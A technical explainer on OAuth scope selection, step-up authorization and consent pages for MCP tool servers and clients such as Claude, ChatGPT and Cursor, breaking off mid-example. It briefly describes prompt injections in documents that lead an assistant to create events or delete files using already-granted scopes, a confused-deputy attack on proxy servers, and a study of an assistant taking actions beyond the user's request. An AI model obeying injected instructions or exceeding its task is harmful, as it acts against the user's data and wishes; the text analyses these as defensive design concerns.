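Claude requests the scopes listed in the 401 response. If none are listed, it requests everything in `scopes_supported`, and adds `offline_access` if the authorization server lists it. Anthropic warns that this fallback can produce an over-broad consent prompt, and tells developers to include in the 401 response only the scopes their protected tools need.

If the tool server has no list either, Claude departs from MCP's order. It uses the authorization server's own `scopes_supported` instead of omitting the `scope` parameter, according to Anthropic's description of Claude's normal scope selection. That list can be far longer than any one tool server needs, because an authorization server may issue tokens for all of a company's products. If the document server named no scopes and shared an authorization server with the payroll system, Claude could request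 payroll scopes. The `resource` parameter should still stop the payroll system from accepting the token, provided that the authorization server supports the parameter and the payroll system checks the token's audience.

Claude keeps a copy of the metadata for about five minutes and shares it among all users who connect to the same address. If a developer shortens the list of scopes, the first authorization after the copy expires fetches the new list, and everyone who connects later gets it too. If the fetch fails, Claude continues to use the old copy. Tokens that users have already approved keep their scopes, so the correction affects only new requests.

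OpenAI describes `scopes_supported` differently, as an optional list that helps ChatGPT explain the permissions it is about to request. This encourages developers to make the list complete, despite the reason MCP's fallback gives them to keep it short. The conflict appears in OpenAI's own example, where the sample metadata lists `files:read` and `files:write` but the sample 401 response names only `files:read`. A client that follows MCP's order will request only read access from this server. But if a developer copies the metadata and forgets the `scope` value in the response, the same client will request write access as well.

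ChatGPT also requests scopes that identify the user, such as `openid`, `email` and `profile`, whenever the authorization server advertises them. These scopes give no access to documents. With a verified email address, ChatGPT can stop an employee from linking a work account to a personal workspace, if the employer has set up that restriction. Developers need to check that the authorization server has enabled each of these scopes for ChatGPT, because some providers advertise scopes that they don't enable by default.

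Developers can't assume that other clients follow the July 2026 revision. Zuplo's *MCP compatibility matrix*, dated November 2026, covers 22 clients and programming libraries. It lists only two as having reached that revision: MCP Inspector, a testing tool, and MCP's Python library. It lists an older revision for eight and none for the other 12. A client on an older revision may still choose its scopes the same way, but the developer would have to test it to find out.

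Some software can't run the procedure. According to Zuplo's *OAuth 2.1 authentication for MCP servers*, certain agent frameworks accept only a server's address and fixed headers. The Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's library for building agents, doesn't open a browser for the user to sign in. It reports that the server needs authorization and continues without that server's tools. The developer can get a token separately and put it in a header, but then the scopes are whatever the developer requested, and the server's 401 response doesn't affect them.

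### What public servers publish

The letsauth project records how well public tool servers comply with the July 2026 specification. Brennenstuhl reports in *Agent authorization, on the record* that it includes 39 servers and 23 requirements, with the latest observation dated 3 November 2026. A scanner reads the servers' public metadata each night without signing in, and has covered 36 of the 39. Each result lists its date and the method used.

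The requirements include listing `scopes_supported` in the server's metadata, leaving `offline_access` out of the advertised scopes, and giving the address of the metadata document in the 401 response. The table has 897 cells, one for each requirement on each server. The project has observations for 611 of them (68%) and marks the other 286 as unknown. These totals combine all 23 requirements and count cells with an observation whether or not the server passed, so they can't be used to work out how many servers publish their scopes or name them in the challenge.

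Brennenstuhl calls the project an early preview. Its 39 servers include well-known products such as Airtable, Asana, Atlassian and Zoom, which probably have more people working on authorization than most of the nearly 8,000 servers that Zhou and colleagues found. The scan also can't determine whether a published list is minimal, since that depends on what each scope allows and what users need for basic tasks. The document server would meet the requirement to publish a list whether it listed all five of its scopes or only `docs:read`.

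## Adding a permission when a task turns out to need it

Suppose an assistant has connected to the document server with `docs:read` and summarised a contract. The user then asks it to fix the contract's typos. The model produces a call to `edit_document`, which requires `docs:write`. The token is valid but lacks that scope, so the server refuses the call:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
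    scope="docs:write",
    resource_metadata="<address of the metadata document>",
    error_description="Editing requires write permission"
```

The value `insufficient_scope` means a token with more scopes would solve the problem. The `scope` value lists the scopes the call requires. The description is optional and meant for people to read.

This refusal is a scope challenge, and the client's response to it is step-up authorization. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification of 28 July 2026 describes four steps:

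1. The client reads the scopes in the challenge.
2. It combines them with the scopes it requested earlier, which here gives `docs:read docs:write`. This combination is the union of the two sets.
3. It sends the user through authorization again with the combined list.
4. It repeats the original call with the new token. After a few failures it gives up and treats the refusal as permanent.

The new authorization request has the same form as the one at first connection, with a new secret and `state` value, but its `scope` is now `docs:read docs:write`.

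The client can't use its refresh token to get a new permission without asking the user, because a refresh token only renews permissions the user has already approved. A program that acts on its own behalf has no user to ask, so it may abandon the call immediately under the specification.

A server should put every scope the call needs into one challenge. If a tool edits a document and then shares it, requesting `docs:write` first and `docs:share` on the retry will interrupt the user twice for one call. The required scopes may depend on the arguments, but the server should still work them all out before it refuses the call.

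### The loop that WunderGraph found

In March 2026, WunderGraph reported that step-up authorization failed with MCP's own TypeScript library. Soormally had connected the library's example client with the `employees:read` permission and read some employee records. When the client called a tool that updates a record, the browser kept opening for a new authorization.

The server's challenge had correctly specified `employees:write`, but the library replaced its stored scopes with those in the challenge instead of adding to them. The new token could no longer read, so the next request that needed `employees:read` failed. The client then got a token that could read but not write.

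The cost is easy to count for five calls that alternate between reading and writing. Assume that neither scope includes the other, that the client starts without a token, and that the user approves every request:

| Call | Client that replaces scopes | Authorizations so far | Client that combines scopes | Authorizations so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Read | 1 | Read | 1 |
| Write | Write | 2 | Read and write | 2 |
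| Read | Read | 3 | Read and write | 2 |
| Write | Write | 4 | Read and write | 2 |
| Read | Read | 5 | Read and write | 2 |

Replacement needs five authorizations and union needs two. With 100 alternating calls, replacement would need 100 and union would still need two, because a client that keeps its scopes requests each one only once.

A simple retry limit wouldn't spare the user from repeatedly approving the same two permissions, because every call succeeds on its first retry. If one call needs both scopes and the server names only the missing one, a client that replaces its scopes will never complete the call, because each new token lacks the scope that the previous one had.

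### Who keeps track of earlier scopes

The library's behaviour was a reasonable reading of the rules at the time. SEP-835, a proposal to change the specification, added step-up authorization to MCP. Model Context Protocol (2025) lists the proposal among the major changes of the November 2025 revision. Servers were then expected to repeat the client's existing scopes in a challenge, so a client could treat the challenge as the complete list to request and wouldn't have to remember anything.

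MCP's security guide recommended that servers keep their challenges precise. A server that followed this advice would list only `employees:write`, and a client that treated the list as complete would drop `employees:read`. The specification had no rule on whether clients should add the listed permissions to their existing ones or replace them.

Soormally made three objections to having servers repeat old scopes. First, RFC 6750, the OAuth standard that defines the `scope` value in a refusal, uses it for what the requested resource needs, not for what the client has collected so far. Second, servers would have to keep track of each client's permissions. Third, only the client has a record of what it has accumulated over a session. The second objection is the weakest, because the client sends its token with every request and the server can often read the scopes from it, as WunderGraph's own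 workaround does.

Proposal SEP-2350 clarified the division of labour, and the July 2026 revision now has these rules:

| | November 2025 revision | July 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| What the server lists | The scopes for this call, plus existing ones the client still needs | The scopes for this call, with no duty to repeat existing ones |
| What the client does | Unclear whether it merges or replaces | Combines the challenge with its earlier scopes |

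The new text includes all three clarifications that Soormally requested. The change also fits the rest of the revision, which removed MCP's sessions and so left servers with no protocol-level record of what a client did before.

WunderGraph's router lists only the required scopes in its challenge by default. For clients that replace scopes, the `scope_challenge_include_token_scopes` setting adds the scopes already in the token. In the five-call example, this would reduce such a client's authorizations to two. It would make no difference to a client that already combines scopes, since adding the same scope twice has no effect. The setting is therefore a fairly safe choice for a server that has to work with old clients, though the challenge no longer shows exactly what the call needs.

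### How much a server should ask for

A server may also name scopes that the current call doesn't need. The Model Context Protocol's security guide describes three approaches. The minimum approach includes only the scopes the call requires. The approach the guide labels "recommended" adds related scopes that users often need together, and the extended approach also adds scopes the client is likely to need soon.

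On the document server, suppose the developer considers sharing to be related to editing and expects some users to delete old drafts afterwards. The client already has `docs:read` and calls `edit_document`. The table counts all the prompts the user sees, including the one at first connection, and lists the scopes still unused when the task ends:

| Approach | Scopes in the challenge | Edit only | Edit, then share | Edit, share, then delete |
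|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | `docs:write` | 2 prompts, none unused | 3 prompts, none unused | 4 prompts, none unused |
| Recommended | `docs:write docs:share` | 2 prompts, `docs:share` unused | 2 prompts, none unused | 3 prompts, none unused |
| Extended | `docs:write docs:share docs:delete` | 2 prompts, `docs:share` and `docs:delete` unused | 2 prompts, `docs:delete` unused | 2 prompts, none unused |

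If a user only wants typos fixed, the larger requests save no prompts and let the assistant share or delete the contract. They save prompts only if the user goes on to do what the developer predicted. If one edit in five leads to sharing, including `docs:share` saves one user in five a prompt and gives the other four a permission they don't need. Even in the last column, the extended approach lets the assistant delete documents before anyone has asked it to.

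The client can't correct an oversized request, because it has to treat every permission in the challenge as necessary for the call. The user can't tell that the server included `docs:share` only because a later call might need it.

Despite the guide's label, the minimum approach is the better default when the extra scopes allow a different kind of harm. Adding a related scope makes more sense when the harm is small and the combination is very common, such as permission to read comments alongside permission to read documents. The extended approach comes close to bundling unrelated privileges to avoid later prompts, which the same guide lists as a mistake.

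### Working out the scopes in advance

With step-up authorization, the client detects a missing permission only when a call fails. In *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, Jia and Peng (2026) of Huawei propose that the assistant work out the scopes for a whole task before starting the task. They submitted the proposal as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the OAuth standards, on 10 February 2026 and renewed it on 14 August. The draft is a work in progress, not a standard.

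Under the draft, each tool's description may include a `security` field that lists the scopes the tool needs and can point to its authorization server. The assistant plans the task, looks up the scopes for each step and groups them by authorization server. It removes duplicates and any scope that another already covers, then asks the user for permission once per group.

In the draft's example, an assistant needs `drive.read` to read a document, `drive.write` to update it and `calendar.write` to create calendar events. Step-up authorization could prompt the user three times. If `drive.write` includes `drive.read`, the assistant can instead request `drive.write` and `calendar.write` in a single prompt. The single prompt also prevents the task from stopping halfway because the user declined `calendar.write` after the document was updated.

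The drawback is that the assistant can already write to the calendar while it reads the document. If the document contains a prompt injection that tells the assistant to create an event, the call to create it will succeed. Step-up authorization would at least have shown the user a request for calendar access. Permissions can also outlast the step that needed them, a related problem that Jia and Peng call residual privilege. They recommend exchanging the token for a narrower one after each step and revoking it when the task ends. They also warn that users may approve a long list of permissions without understanding it, and suggest grouping the permissions by step.

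The method suits fixed workflows best, such as a weekly report that always uses the same four tools. For an open-ended request, a model often has to read something before it can determine which tools it needs. If it plans for every possibility, it will request scopes for steps it never takes. The draft therefore still requires assistants to handle scope challenges. A plan made before the assistant reads any outside material could also help the client detect a later challenge for a scope outside the plan, which would be a reason to warn the user.

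The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no standard field for a tool's scopes yet. According to the June 2026 charter of MCP's Authorization Interest Group, a working group on tool scopes was dealing with this, along with step-up authorization and how clients accumulate scopes.

### What clients do in practice

#### Claude

Claude combines the scopes in a 403 challenge with those the server listed when the user first connected. But according to Anthropic's documentation as of 12 July 2026, Claude doesn't reliably carry forward scopes from an earlier step-up.

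On the document server, Claude would start with `docs:read` and could add `docs:write` for an edit. A later challenge for `docs:share` might produce a token with `docs:read` and `docs:share` but not `docs:write`, so the next edit would require another authorization. This is a milder form of WunderGraph's loop, since Claude always keeps the starting scopes.

Anthropic tells developers to prevent this by including any existing permissions the user still needs in each 403 response. That advice follows the November 2025 rules. The July revision, published about two weeks after the advice, made this the client's job. A server usually can't predict which permissions the user will need again, so in practice it would have to copy all the scopes from the token, as WunderGraph's setting does.

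Claude also stores only the latest challenge for each user and server, for up to 15 minutes. If two calls fail at about the same time, one for lack of `docs:write` and the other for lack of `docs:share`, the second challenge overwrites the first. The user may approve sharing and then find that the edit fails again. If the 403 response names no scopes, Claude falls back on its normal scope selection, which may request the same insufficient scopes or far too many.

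Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, has had separate problems, and its developers have fixed several of them. MintMCP's *MCP fixes and known issues in Claude*, a software vendor's list of releases, gives these dates in 2026:

| Release | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.49 | 19 February | Added step-up authorization |
| 2.1.85 | 26 March | Fixed step-up failing when the client had a refresh token |
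| 2.1.118 | 22 April | Fixed the client silently refreshing its token, instead of asking the user, when a challenge named a scope the token already had |
| 2.1.196 | 29 June | Stopped requesting the authorization server's whole list when nothing specified a scope |

#### Cursor

On 23 February 2026, a developer reported that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, showed the error from a failed call but gave the user no way to approve the missing scope. The developer wrote that users had to log out completely and repeat the whole authorization (gurudatta-stripe, 2026, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*). A Cursor employee offered to pass on the report but had trouble finding a server to test it with, because every server the employee used granted the same permissions as the user's account.

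The developer replied with the headers from a real refusal, which listed `product_write` as the required permission. The posted headers lack the commas that HTTP requires between parameters. If the server sent them that way, a strict client might have failed to read them, but this wouldn't explain why Cursor had no button for updating permissions. No fix had appeared in the discussion by April 2026.

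Client developers have little reason to support step-up authorization if few servers use it. But if clients can't request additional scopes when a task needs them, server developers have little reason to divide their scopes.

#### ChatGPT

As of August 2026, the documentation for the Apps SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for connecting services to ChatGPT, still called for a challenge inside the tool's result. The sample challenge is marked `insufficient_scope` but doesn't name a scope. The developer has to list the scopes in the tool's declaration so that the consent page is accurate. The SDK therefore still conflicted with MCP in the way a developer had described in *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*.

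Another developer, Tarun_Agarwal, reported in *ChatGPT does not re-trigger OAuth on 401 + WWW-Authenticate for MCP tool calls* that ChatGPT didn't reopen the sign-in page after a token expired, even though the server returned a 401 response with the correct header. ChatGPT only told the user in text to authenticate again. OpenAI promised to investigate but had posted no solution by April 2026. This case involved an expired token, not a missing scope, but a server that relies on HTTP refusals for step-up could run into the same behaviour.

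When ChatGPT requests additional scopes, it may send the authorization server an identity token from the user's earlier sign-in. If the server supports this, the user can approve the new scopes without repeating the full login.

Developers can't yet rely on the July rules. OpenAI's guide follows them on checking the issuer's name but still links to the November 2025 revision for the overall authorization procedure. Server developers should test what each important client requests after both the first and second step-ups, because Claude's documented problem wouldn't appear until the second.

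### What the union rule does to a grant over time

Combining scopes stops the loop, but it also means that the grant only gets larger. Suppose a user works with the same assistant for four days and approves each request:

| Day | Task | New scope | Grant afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Summarise a contract | `docs:read` | `docs:read` |
| Tuesday | Fix its typos | `docs:write` | `docs:read docs:write` |
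| Wednesday | Delete an old draft | `docs:delete` | `docs:read docs:write docs:delete` |
| Thursday | Summarise another contract | None | `docs:read docs:write docs:delete` |

Thursday's task is the same as Monday's, but the assistant can now also edit and delete documents. If the second contract contains a prompt injection that tells the model to delete the first, the server will accept the call without a new consent prompt, though it would have refused the same call on Monday.

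The specification's procedure has no step for removing scopes when a task ends. The security guide tells servers to accept tokens with reduced scopes, so a client could get a narrower token for Thursday's summary if the authorization server supports this. But the client would need to know that Wednesday's task was over, which isn't always clear in a long conversation. A client that drops a scope too early will have to ask for it again.

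The union rule can also bring back a scope that the user has refused. Suppose the client holds `docs:read` and requests `docs:delete`, and the user declines. Later the user asks for an edit, and the server's challenge names only `docs:write`. The specification isn't consistent about what the client should add to it. The step-up procedure refers to scopes the client previously requested, while the section on choosing scopes refers to scopes it was previously granted. The difference matters here:

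| Scopes the client keeps | New request |
|---|---|
| Previously requested | `docs:read docs:delete docs:write` |
| Previously granted | `docs:read docs:write` |

In the first case, a user who wants the typos fixed has to decide again whether to allow deletion. Unless the authorization server lets users decline individual scopes, as Cloudflare's does, the user must either allow deletion or give up the edit.

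Keeping the granted scopes is the better choice because it preserves permissions the client already has, which is the rule's stated purpose, without repeating a request that the user refused. The client can find out which scopes it received, because OAuth requires an authorization server to report the scopes it issued if they differ from those requested.

The security guide separately advises clients to remember recent failures so they don't keep asking for denied scopes. This helps when the model repeats the `delete_document` call. It won't prevent the problem above unless the client also removes the denied scope from the list it uses for later requests.

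### Permission is not proof that the user is present

On Wednesday the user approved `docs:delete` and watched the assistant delete a draft. If the assistant calls `delete_document` again late Thursday night, it already has the necessary scope, so step-up authorization doesn't apply. The server may still require confirmation that the user is present.

RFC 9470, an OAuth standard for step-up authentication, covers this situation. In an article of 1 September 2026, WorkOS compares it with MCP's similarly named procedure:

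| | Step-up authorization in MCP | Step-up authentication in RFC 9470 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | May this client do this? | Has the user signed in recently and securely enough? |
| HTTP status | 403 | 401 |
| Error | `insufficient_scope` | `insufficient_user_authentication` |
| What the challenge specifies | `scope` | `acr_values` for the strength of the sign-in, `max_age` for how old it may be |
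| What the client needs | More scopes | A new sign-in, with no additional scopes |

A client that confuses the two could request more permissions just when the server lacks evidence that anyone is watching. The difference matters more for assistants than for ordinary web applications because an assistant can work unattended for days. Refreshing a token doesn't change the user's last sign-in time, so the server may be relying on a sign-in from last week.

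MCP hasn't adopted RFC 9470. A server could send the error anyway, but MCP doesn't define how a client should pass the required sign-in age to the authorization server. WorkOS has an interest in pointing out this gap because it sells software for confirming such actions, but the July specification's list of standards does omit RFC 9470.

In the meantime, a server can pause the call and use MCP's URL mode elicitation to send the user to a web page to confirm the deletion. The server has to check that the person who opens the page is the user who made the request, since an attacker could start a deletion and send the link to somebody else. MCP forbids using this feature in place of its normal authorization. Asking an already authorized user to confirm an action appears to be acceptable, though WorkOS notes that the specification doesn't clearly define the boundary between the two.

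WorkOS recommends requiring a fresh sign-in on that page and tying the approval to the user and the exact arguments of the call. Otherwise the assistant could use approval for deleting an old draft to delete the contract. The approval should also expire quickly and work only once.

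## Asking the user for consent

A requested scope becomes part of a grant only when somebody approves it. This is usually the user, on a consent page in the browser, though in an organisation an administrator may already have consented for the members. To decide, the user needs to know which client is asking, what it may do, whose data it may reach, how long the access lasts, and where the authorization server will send the result. For an assistant that wants to read from the document server, the page might look like this:

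```
Allow the application at assistant.example to use your documents?

It may:      Read every document that you can open
Account:     Your work account
Lasts:       Until you withdraw access
Returns to:  assistant.example
```

MCP's most detailed rules for consent pages concern proxy servers. A proxy server is a tool server that stands in front of another company's service, such as a calendar, and carries out the assistant's requests there. The Model Context Protocol's security guide requires a proxy server to show its own consent page, which must include three of the five items:

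| What the user needs to know | Required on a proxy server's page? |
|---|---|
| Which client is asking | Yes, by name |
| What it may do | Yes, the specific scopes at the other service |
| Whose data it may reach | No |
| How long the access lasts | No |
| Where the result goes | Yes, the client's registered redirect address |

The page also has to stop other websites from submitting an approval in the user's name, or from loading the page in a hidden frame and tricking the user into clicking "Allow".

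If the consent page doesn't name the account, someone who uses both a personal and a work account can easily approve access to the wrong one. Cloudflare (2026) went further in April and let users choose which of their accounts an application may reach. If the client has asked for `offline_access`, the page should also tell the user that access may continue after the task ends.

Even when the scopes are listed, the user may not understand them. On the document server, the label `docs:admin` doesn't show that the client could make the server delete almost everything it holds. Auth0, which sells sign-in software, condenses the scopes for each service into one line by default, such as "Messages: read and write your messages". Auth0 considers this sufficient for many applications, but not where the scopes have very different implications. A one-line summary of the document server's five scopes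 would make deletion and outside sharing easy to miss among harmless permissions, so deletion and outside sharing should each have their own line.

### How an attacker can skip the consent page

A proxy server can expose its users to an attack in which they never see a consent page at all. The security guide lists four conditions, all of which must hold. Here they are for a proxy server in front of a calendar service:

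- The proxy uses one fixed client ID at the calendar service, whichever assistant is making the request.
- The proxy lets assistants register themselves automatically, and each gets its own client ID at the proxy.
- The calendar service stores a cookie in the user's browser after the first approval and doesn't ask again.
- The proxy doesn't ask for consent to each assistant before it sends the user to the calendar service.

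The attack then works as follows:

1. The user connects a genuine assistant through the proxy and approves the request on the calendar service's page. The calendar service stores its cookie.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives the attacker's own website as the redirect address.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts an authorization for this new client.
4. The user clicks the link. The calendar service finds the cookie, skips its consent page and sends a code to the proxy.
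5. The proxy exchanges the code for a calendar token. It then issues a code of its own and sends it to the new client's redirect address, which is the attacker's website.
6. The attacker exchanges the proxy's code for a token and can now use the calendar through the proxy as that user.

Security engineers call this a confused deputy attack, because the attacker gets a program to use its legitimate authority on the attacker's behalf. The calendar service recorded the user's approval in step 1 under the proxy's client ID, so the approval covers every client behind the proxy. PKCE doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker's client started the request and already has the secret needed to redeem the code.

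To fix this, the proxy keeps its own record of which clients each user has approved and checks it before contacting the calendar service. When the user clicks the link, the proxy finds that this user has never approved the attacker's client, so it shows its own page with the client's name, the calendar scopes and the attacker's redirect address. The calendar service's cookie no longer matters, because the browser doesn't reach that service unless the user agrees. The drawback is that users see an extra page for each new client.

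The guide also warns about mistakes that would defeat this check. If the proxy stores its record in a cookie, the cookie must name the client, since recording only that the user has consented would recreate the original problem. The redirect address must match the registered one exactly. The proxy also uses a random `state` value to check that a returning browser went through the consent page. It must set the cookie that holds this value only after the user approves. If it sets the cookie when the page first appears, an attacker can craft a request that bypasses the page.

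The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 security text requires this separate consent for clients that register automatically. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), an IETF draft, sets a similar rule for clients that identify themselves by a web address. An authorization server that remembers an approval must tie it to both the client and the server the client is requesting access to. Approving an assistant for the marketing department's document server would therefore not approve it for the personnel server.

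### Which client is asking

The separate record ensures that the user sees a page, but the user still has to recognise that the wrong client is asking. A client preferably identifies itself with a Client ID Metadata Document, the file whose web address serves as its client ID. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the file must contain at least three fields:

```
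{
  "client_id": "<address of this file on assistant.example>",
  "client_name": "Example Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["<return address on assistant.example>"]
}
```

When a client sends this address, the authorization server fetches the file. It checks that the `client_id` in the file exactly matches the file's address, that the redirect address in the request is on the list, and that the file has the required fields.

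These checks establish that whoever controls `assistant.example` published the file, but not that the client's name is accurate. Anyone could publish a similar file on `free-tools.example`, call the client "Example Assistant" and copy the real assistant's logo. That file would pass every check, and users could tell the two clients apart only if the consent page showed the host name as well as the client's name and logo.

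The official texts differ on what to display:

| Text | What the consent page should show |
|---|---|
| MCP's diagram of the procedure | The client's name |
| MCP's security text | The host name of the redirect address (required) |
| Parecki and Smith's draft | The host name of the client ID (recommended); the server may leave out the name and logo |
| Anthropic's developer guide | The host name of the client ID, not the client's name, as the party asking for access |

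A developer who follows only the diagram will build the weakest consent page. Anthropic also advises servers to require the redirect address to be on the same site as the client's file, so that the two host names match. A server that accepts different hosts should show both, because one identifies the client and the other shows where the authorization code will go.

A host name helps only if the user knows which one to expect, so authorization servers can add their own precautions. Parecki and Smith suggest an extra warning for the first 100 users who authorize a client, or for recently registered domains. Slides from an IETF meeting propose showing only the domain name at first, removing the largest warning after about 10 users and displaying the client's name after about 100. User thresholds are easy to automate, but they measure a client's popularity rather than its honesty. If an attacker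 persuaded enough early users to authorize a malicious client, later victims would see fewer warnings, while a genuine client might never reach 100 users on a small company's server.

The file can also change after the user approves the client. Its owner could alter the name or add a redirect address, and someone who acquired the expired domain could take over the client's identity. Parecki and Smith therefore advise authorization servers to consider asking for consent again after significant changes.

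#### The weakness with localhost

A desktop assistant often listens on a temporary port at `localhost`, a hostname that refers to the user's own computer, and the browser delivers the authorization code there. The metadata file can list `localhost` as a redirect address, but it can't prove which program on the computer is listening.

A malicious program on the same computer can exploit this by giving the address of a genuine client's file as its own client ID and listening on a local port. The consent page then shows the genuine client's name and host name, because the file belongs to that client. If the user approves, the browser delivers the code to the malicious program. The port number doesn't expose the malicious program either, because desktop clients often pick a new port each time, so Anthropic tells servers to ignore the port when they compare addresses.

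MCP's July text recommends an additional warning for clients whose redirect addresses are all on `localhost`. The warning may help a user who wasn't trying to connect anything. It doesn't help a user who is connecting an assistant to tell the genuine one from an impostor, since both trigger the same warning.

The text also allows authorization servers to require attestation, which is evidence that a request comes from a genuine copy of the application. In one design that Parecki and Smith describe, the application uses operating system features to prove to its developer's server that it is genuine. That server then signs a statement that the application can show to the authorization server. The malicious program can't simply copy this statement from a public file, but developers have to run an additional service.

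### Letting the user decline part of a request

On a traditional consent page, a user who objects to one scope has to refuse the whole request. Cloudflare's optional scopes, introduced in August 2026, let the user decline part of the request, as Vargas, Bouhmad and Rodríguez explain in *From all-or-nothing to task-based OAuth consent*.

The developer who configures the client decides which scopes are optional. Their example client can request four scopes:

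| Scope | What it covers | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| `user-details.read` | Reading the user's details | Required |
| `workers-scripts.write` | Changing programs that run on Cloudflare's network | Required |
| `workers-kv-storage.write` | Changing stored data | Optional |
| `zone.read` | Reading the settings of a website's domain | Optional |

The page covers only the scopes in the current request. If the client requests all four, the user can deselect either or both of the last two. The token then contains only the scopes the user approved.

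With all-or-nothing consent, the user in this example can grant four scopes or none. Optional scopes add three more choices, but they don't allow every combination. A user who wants the client to have only read access still has to grant `workers-scripts.write` or refuse the request. According to Cloudflare's user documentation, the page has a "Read only" button, but it affects only the optional scopes, so in this example it would leave `workers-scripts.write` selected.

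Developers who mark every scope as required, or who never use the feature, therefore keep the old all-or-nothing page. InfoQ contrasts this with GitHub, where users can reduce a request without the developer's agreement and the application detects the change afterwards. Cloudflare's approach protects applications from losing a permission they can't work without, but it relies on developers to be honest about what their applications need. InfoQ suggests requiring read access to whatever the agent queries and making write access optional. On the document server, `docs:read` would be required and the other four scopes optional.

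If a later call needs a scope that the user declined, the user has to authorize the client again and grant that scope, according to Cloudflare's notice for its API's MCP server. The user has to return to the browser for this, in addition to answering any prompts from step-up authorization, but by then the user knows which task needs the scope. Until the user grants it, the client should disable the affected feature and explain why, so that the user doesn't mistake a refused permission for a broken connection.

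Cloudflare selects every requested scope by default. The user has to open an editing panel to remove any, so someone who clicks "Authorize" straight away grants the full request, as on the old page.

### Whether people read and refuse permission lists

In the research on user consent, the studies of OAuth permission lists don't involve AI assistants, and the studies of AI assistants test prompts for individual actions instead.

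In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) propose a system that filters a user's data before an application receives it. They surveyed 100 US participants online about granting access to Zoom, Uber and the note-taking application Notability. For each application, participants saw either the usual broad OAuth request or a narrower one.

Between 91% and 97% of participants in the *OAuthHub* survey understood that the broad requests gave full access to their data. For Zoom, 42.5% said they were unlikely to grant the broad request, compared with 12.0% for the narrow one. The share unlikely to agree was also lower for the narrow request by 56% for Uber and 78% for Notability. This supports the MCP guide's warning that users turn down requests for excessive scopes. But the choices were hypothetical, and participants had to say what each request meant before saying whether they would grant it. The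 survey therefore shows only that people can understand such a page when they pay attention.

In an older study of real accounts, *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) surveyed 432 Google users, then asked 214 of them to install a browser extension that listed the applications with access to their accounts. Most participants were only slightly concerned or not concerned about that access, and 79% rarely or never reviewed it. They worried more about applications seeing their email address than about broader access to calendars, messages or stored files, possibly because they assumed that Google had vetted the applications. The results suggest that people who have approved a broad request seldom reconsider it. This doesn't contradict the later survey, because an application that a user had refused would not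 have been on the account.

The largest of the studies on AI assistants is a simulation, Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* It analysed data from 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised an assistant through a scripted day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the extra actions. Thirty of them allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because it seemed useful. Without that call, the figure falls to about 32%. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant read private messages that the task didn't require.

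Another group of 35 first set rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions outside the task, they approved 66.8%. The two groups' approval rates aren't directly comparable, because actions that a participant had ruled out never produced a prompt, and because Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment. But even counting the ruled-out actions as blocked, about 60% of the actions outside the task went ahead in this group.

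In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) questioned 16 regular users of AI agents before testing a new kind of permission prompt. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. The sample is small and came partly from university mailing lists, but the participants had more experience with agents than most people.

In the test itself, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions when the prompt offered limits, such as access to a single folder only, and in 13.3% when it offered only unlimited use of a tool. People who want fewer interruptions may accept a narrow permission if the page makes it as easy to choose as a broad one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found, through interviews and a survey of software practitioners, that users also care whether an action matches what they wanted and whether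 they can undo it.

These habits are a reason for a page like Cloudflare's to leave optional scopes unselected when they allow deletion, outside sharing or other changes that are hard to undo. Users who approve without reading would then grant less access, and those who need the extra scopes could still select them.

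## Restricting scopes across an organisation

In a company of 2,000 people, consent pages leave up to 2,000 employees to decide separately what the same assistant may do on the same document server. An administrator can limit those decisions at five points. The table starts at the assistant and ends at the data:

| Control | Example setting | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
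| Which servers members may connect | Approve the document server only | Connections to servers that nobody has vetted | Everything the document server offers |
| Which members may use each server | Legal and records teams | An engineer's assistant reaching contracts | Every tool, for those two teams |
| Which scopes the client may request | `docs:read` and `docs:write` | Deletion, sharing and retention changes through this client | Any edit to any document the member can edit |
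| Which tools the client may call | Block `edit_document` for the legal team | Edits through this assistant | Edits by anyone who steals a token with `docs:write` |
| What the service holding the data allows | Each member's own rights | Access to other people's files through any client | Anything the member could do by hand |

A call has to pass all five controls, so the strictest one sets the limit. But the first four usually apply only to the assistant that the company administers. An employee could avoid them by connecting a work mailbox to a personal Claude account. Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your Enterprise* describes a setting that blocks such connections for 21 services, including Gmail, Google Drive, Microsoft 365 and Slack. The setting leaves existing connections in place, and Claude allows the connection if a service doesn't share the account's identity.

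### Enterprise-Managed Authorization, message by message

In the ordinary OAuth procedure, the client deals directly with each server's authorization server, and the connection isn't visible to the company's identity provider. An MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization adds the identity provider to this procedure. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced on 18 June that the extension was stable. An administrator approves a server once, and it is already connected when members first sign in to the assistant.

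The extension relies on a signed statement called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. An IETF draft of the same name defines it (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026). Suppose a member of the records team wants to use the document server.

The member first signs in to the assistant through the identity provider. The client receives an identity token that confirms who the member is, and often a refresh token. The identity token is meant only for the client, so the document server's authorization server shouldn't accept it.

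The client therefore asks the identity provider to exchange it for an ID-JAG (client authentication omitted, special characters left unencoded):

```
POST /oauth2/token HTTP/1.1
Host: <identity provider>

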